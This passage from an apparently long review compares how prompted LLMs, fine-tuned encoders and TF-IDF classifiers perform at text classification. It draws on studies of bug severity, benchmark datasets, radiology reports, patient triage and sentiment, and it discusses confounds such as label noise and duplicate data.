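| Nothing | .20 | .20 | 1.00 | .16 |
| Key panel | .10 | .25 | 2.50 | .17 |

The correction changes the model's choice from "processor" to "key panel". But it treats all labels as equally likely beforehand, while key-panel repairs make up only 6.7% of the GE records. Multiplying the ratios by the class shares, as in the last column, makes "processor" the top choice again. A developer who wants as many correct labels as possible should therefore include the shares, but one who cares most about finding the rare class may prefer to leave them out.

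*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses random words from the task's own documents as the meaningless text, instead of "N/A", so that the correction also covers preferences triggered by the field's vocabulary.

Calibration doesn't remove other associations from pretraining. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* compared the gender biases of pretrained Mistral, Falcon and Llama models with the biases the same models showed when prompted to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The two were correlated at .94 or higher, and at .92 or higher even when the prompt explicitly asked for fair or biased behaviour.

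### Bug reports sorted by severity

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (October 2026) tested six TF-IDF classifiers, an encoder called CodeBERT, and two generative models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same 2,000 documents, so their results can be compared directly. Each classifier labelled reports of faults in the Eclipse programming software as critical, major, minor or trivial. The researchers drew 5,000 reports per class and used 16,000 of the 20,000 for training.

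The six TF-IDF classifiers had macro-F1 scores between .430 and .489. The table shows one of them, which combines the votes of four simpler classifiers.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Recall, critical | Recall, major | Recall, minor | Recall, trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, four classifiers voting | .479 | .51 | .31 | .46 | .66 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | .518 | .47 | .44 | .51 | .65 |
| Llama 3, zero-shot | .305 | .16 | .45 | .83 | .04 |
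| Qwen 2.5, zero-shot | .321 | .13 | .37 | .89 | .13 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | .526 | .36 | .71 | .49 | .55 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | .485 | .69 | .34 | .21 | .83 |

Without fine-tuning, the generative models did worse than every TF-IDF classifier. About two thirds of their answers were recorded as "minor", although only a quarter of the reports were. This may reflect a bias toward that label, but the program that read the answers also recorded "minor" whenever it found no valid label. The researchers didn't keep the raw answers, so nobody can tell how often that happened.

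Differences in what the labels meant may also have contributed. The prompt reserved "critical" for crashes, data loss and security holes, and "trivial" for cosmetic problems and typos. When the zero-shot models labeled a report "critical", they were right at least 70% of the time, but they found at most 16% of the critical reports. The people who filed the reports apparently used "critical" more loosely than the prompt defined it.

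Fine-tuning seems to have helped a great deal, raising macro-F1 by .221 for Llama and .164 for Qwen. But the fine-tuned and zero-shot runs used different model versions and software, so training may not account for the whole gain. Fine-tuned Llama beat CodeBERT by only .007, with a 95% interval from −.017 to .032. Its lead may have been small partly because the training loss covered the whole bug report as well as the label, which was only six or seven tokens long, so most of the training went into predicting the text of bug reports. Llama also took 1.31 seconds per report on a laptop, 27 times as long as CodeBERT.

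The two fine-tuned models made very different errors despite having the same training data and settings. Llama labelled 293 of the 495 critical reports "major", while Qwen correctly labelled most critical reports but called 279 of the 491 minor ones "trivial". Each model was trained only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

Duplicate reports inflated the TF-IDF classifiers' scores. The public dataset contains 60,000 duplicate rows, and 159 of the 2,000 test reports had the same text as a training report. Removing them lowered the TF-IDF scores by up to .031, CodeBERT's by .010 and fine-tuned Llama's by .002. A random forest on TF-IDF features was right on 86% of the test reports whose text and label were in the training data, and on 46% of the others. For Llama, the figures were 56% and 52%. A developer who doesn't remove duplicates before splitting the data may conclude that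 word counts work better than they do.

The balanced sample also doesn't show how the models would do on ordinary, skewed data. In the full collection, excluding feature requests and reports with the default label "normal", 49% of reports are major and only 7% are trivial. If each model kept the same error rates within each class, macro-F1 on this distribution would fall to .517 for Llama, .462 for CodeBERT and .405 for Qwen. Qwen would lose the most because it predicts "trivial" so often, and about three quarters of those predictions would be wrong when trivial reports are rare. These figures are only estimates, but they suggest that Llama could have a real advantage over CodeBERT on skewed data.

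None of the classifiers did well, probably in part because the labels are noisy. An earlier study found that about half of the duplicate reports in Eclipse and two similar projects had conflicting severities. The two generative models are also small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024), a larger model, a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, outperformed the encoder RoBERTa-large.

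### How many labels a small model needs to overtake a general one

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how much labelled data encoders need to overtake generative models. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on increasingly large samples of eight datasets, with 100 runs each. The generative models included GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The table shows the average number of labelled texts the best encoder needed to overtake the best generative model of each kind.

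| Task | Classes | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 375 | 750 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 250 | 200 |
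| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that an encoder needs about 100 labels on average to outperform a general model. The medians in the table are higher, at about 200 labels against zero-shot models and 340 against few-shot ones, because they compare the encoders with the strongest general model on each dataset. To be ahead even after an unlucky run, an encoder needed two to three times as many labels on average, and on some tasks it never reached that point.

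Encoders needed fewer labels on tasks with more classes here, whereas BERT needed more labels to beat word counts on 20-class tasks. The kind of task may explain this pattern better than the number of classes. All the tasks here with many classes sort texts by topic or purpose, where particular words often give the answer, while some of the two-class tasks require close reading.

Fine-tuned generative models were much harder to outperform. With only ten labelled texts, they scored close to their full-dataset results. This makes LoRA attractive for a shop with 240 training records, though all eight datasets are public and some may have been in the models' pretraining text. The models would not have that advantage on a private workshop's repair records.

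Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, tested 16 datasets and also found that fine-tuned encoders could outperform prompted generative models. Their encoders trained on all the available labels, usually thousands, and most of their generative models had at most 7 billion weights. With stronger general models, the encoders in both studies would need more labelled examples to come out ahead.

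### Which tasks suit which model

In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared four fine-tuned encoders with generative models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They also trained small classifiers on the generative models' internal vectors, much like a linear probe on BERT. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best model of each kind.

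| Task | Encoder, fine-tuned | Classifier on internal vectors | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.6 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| The same, with emoji replacing words | 85.4 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
| The same, with words that sound alike | 84.5 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Legal text in program code | 96.0 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| False statements | 75.7 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

The encoders won or tied on every task except recognising false statements. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that this is because disguised insults follow regular patterns that an encoder can learn from labelled examples, whereas no training set can cover all the facts needed to judge whether a statement is true.

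In the middle column, a classifier trained on the internal vectors beat zero-shot prompting on all six tasks, by 12 points on legal text. This suggests that prompting also fell short because the generative models had computed much of the information needed but, without labelled examples, didn't convert it into the dataset's labels. Size also helped. On the undisguised hate speech, GPT-4o had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 65.9 for the small model and 89.4 for the best encoder.

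### Radiology reports and patients' messages

In *Classification of Radiological Text in Small and Imbalanced Datasets* (Beliveau, Kaas and colleagues, 2024), the data were specialist, skewed and scarce all at once. The researchers labelled about 1,000 Danish brain-scan reports for each of three abnormalities linked to epilepsy. For one of these, a malformation of the cortex, 877 reports were negative and the other 245 fell into three classes by how certain the radiologist was. These are the macro-F1 scores:

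| Model | Cortical malformation (4 classes) | Scarring in the temporal lobe (3 classes) | Abnormal hippocampus (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder | .75 | .88 | .71 |
| Llama 3 70B, few-shot | .53 | .62 | .69 |
| Danish model with 7 billion weights, few-shot | .45 | .71 | .65 |

Llama came within two points of the best encoder on the simple question of whether the hippocampus was abnormal. It fell more than 20 points behind on the two tasks with grades of certainty, which depend on how the clinicians chose to distinguish "probable" from "positive." Translation may have added errors, since Beliveau and colleagues gave Llama an English version of each report, but the Danish model needed no translation and also did badly on those tasks. The encoders were trained for 50 epochs with extra weight on the rare classes, so they avoided the short training behind many of BERT's poor results.

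Prompting did better than fine-tuning in a more recent study, *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li sorted 300 patient messages by the care needed, from self-care (144 messages) to emergency treatment (26).

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | F1, emergency |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | .348 | .071 |
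| BioBERT, fine-tuned | .378 | .264 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 12 examples | .464 | .379 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 examples | .475 | .557 |

The trained classifiers were at a serious disadvantage because their 700 training labels came from another generative model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers changed 38% of the labels the same model gave the test messages, so BioBERT may have learned from many labels that reviewers would have rejected. The test labels also started as Claude's suggestions, which could favour another Claude model, although Llama scored almost as high.

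Without examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored .374, no better than BioBERT. Twelve human-checked examples raised its score by .10, probably by showing the boundaries between classes. Even with them, no model had an F1 above .35 on messages that needed urgent but not emergency attention.

### What current models have changed

Larger and newer models have closed much of the gap, at least where the labels have their ordinary meaning. Two studies compared them with encoders and word counts. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the sentiment of Nepali political tweets in October. *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol* (Vega Barajas, 2026) tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 on students' comments about teaching. The scores are macro-F1, and Claude had no labelled examples.

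| Task | Training texts | TF-IDF | Best encoder | Claude, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali sentiment, 3 classes | 2,235 | .766 | .877 | .896 |
| Nepali sentiment, 5 classes | 2,235 | .633 | .734 | .838 |
| Themes of Spanish comments, 4 classes | 932 | .459 | .681 | .854 |
| Sentiment of English comments, 3 classes | 31,500 | .675 | .729 | .668 |

Claude's advantage was largest where some classes were rare. The five-class Nepali training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators labeled strongly negative, and the encoders' average F1 on that class was at most .22. A zero-shot model doesn't learn from the training set, so a shortage of training examples can't hurt it. On the three-class version, where each class had hundreds of examples, the difference between Claude and the best encoder was small enough to be due to chance.

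However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, scored .705 on the five-class task, below two of the encoders. The test also suited prompted models, because Baral and colleagues kept only sentences on which two annotators agreed about the direction of the sentiment, which removed most of the cases where the label depended on one annotator's habits. Claude also labelled sentences in batches of 40 to 60, so it could compare them with each other, while the other models received them one at a time.

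The best encoder in the same study, NepBERTa, scored .877 on the three-class task, but only after the researchers corrected its tokeniser, which by default deleted 45% of the vowel signs and similar marks in the text. Without the correction it scored .793, and Claude would have appeared to lead by ten points instead of two. The corrected NepBERTa reached .833 with only 224 training sentences, well above TF-IDF with ten times as many.

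In the study of teaching comments, the encoders' weights stayed frozen, so the 17-point gap on the Spanish themes probably overstates Claude's lead over a well fine-tuned encoder. The English result shows that a model can fall behind when it doesn't have the rule used to label the data. A comment counted as "positive" if the student gave at least four stars, and people who read the comments agreed with that rule only 82% of the time. A classifier trained on star ratings can learn how students' wording relates to their stars. Claude caught up with the encoder only when the prompt included examples, which raised its score to .720. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did just as well, with .730.

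Fine-tuning seems to help more when the categories are specialized. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion weights classified 95.0% of security documents correctly, compared with 79.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 76.9% for GPT-5. The same Qwen model scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning accounts for only about nine points of its lead, and the rest may reflect how well the test suited that model. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on the detailed subcategories, where it raised Qwen's accuracy from 19% to 48%, compared with 22.5% for Claude Opus 4. The commercial models date from 2025, however, and newer ones may do better.

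None of these studies tested one of the newest models against a well fine-tuned encoder on a few hundred specialist documents with rare classes, but the repair shop could make that comparison itself. A zero-shot model needs no training records, so the shop could test it on all 300 labelled records, including the 20 key-panel repairs. It could then use cross-validation to score BERT and the word-count classifier on the same records. The shop should write its labelling rules into the prompt and repeat the zero-shot test with the labels in a different order. If many answers change, they depend on the prompt's layout as well as on the records.
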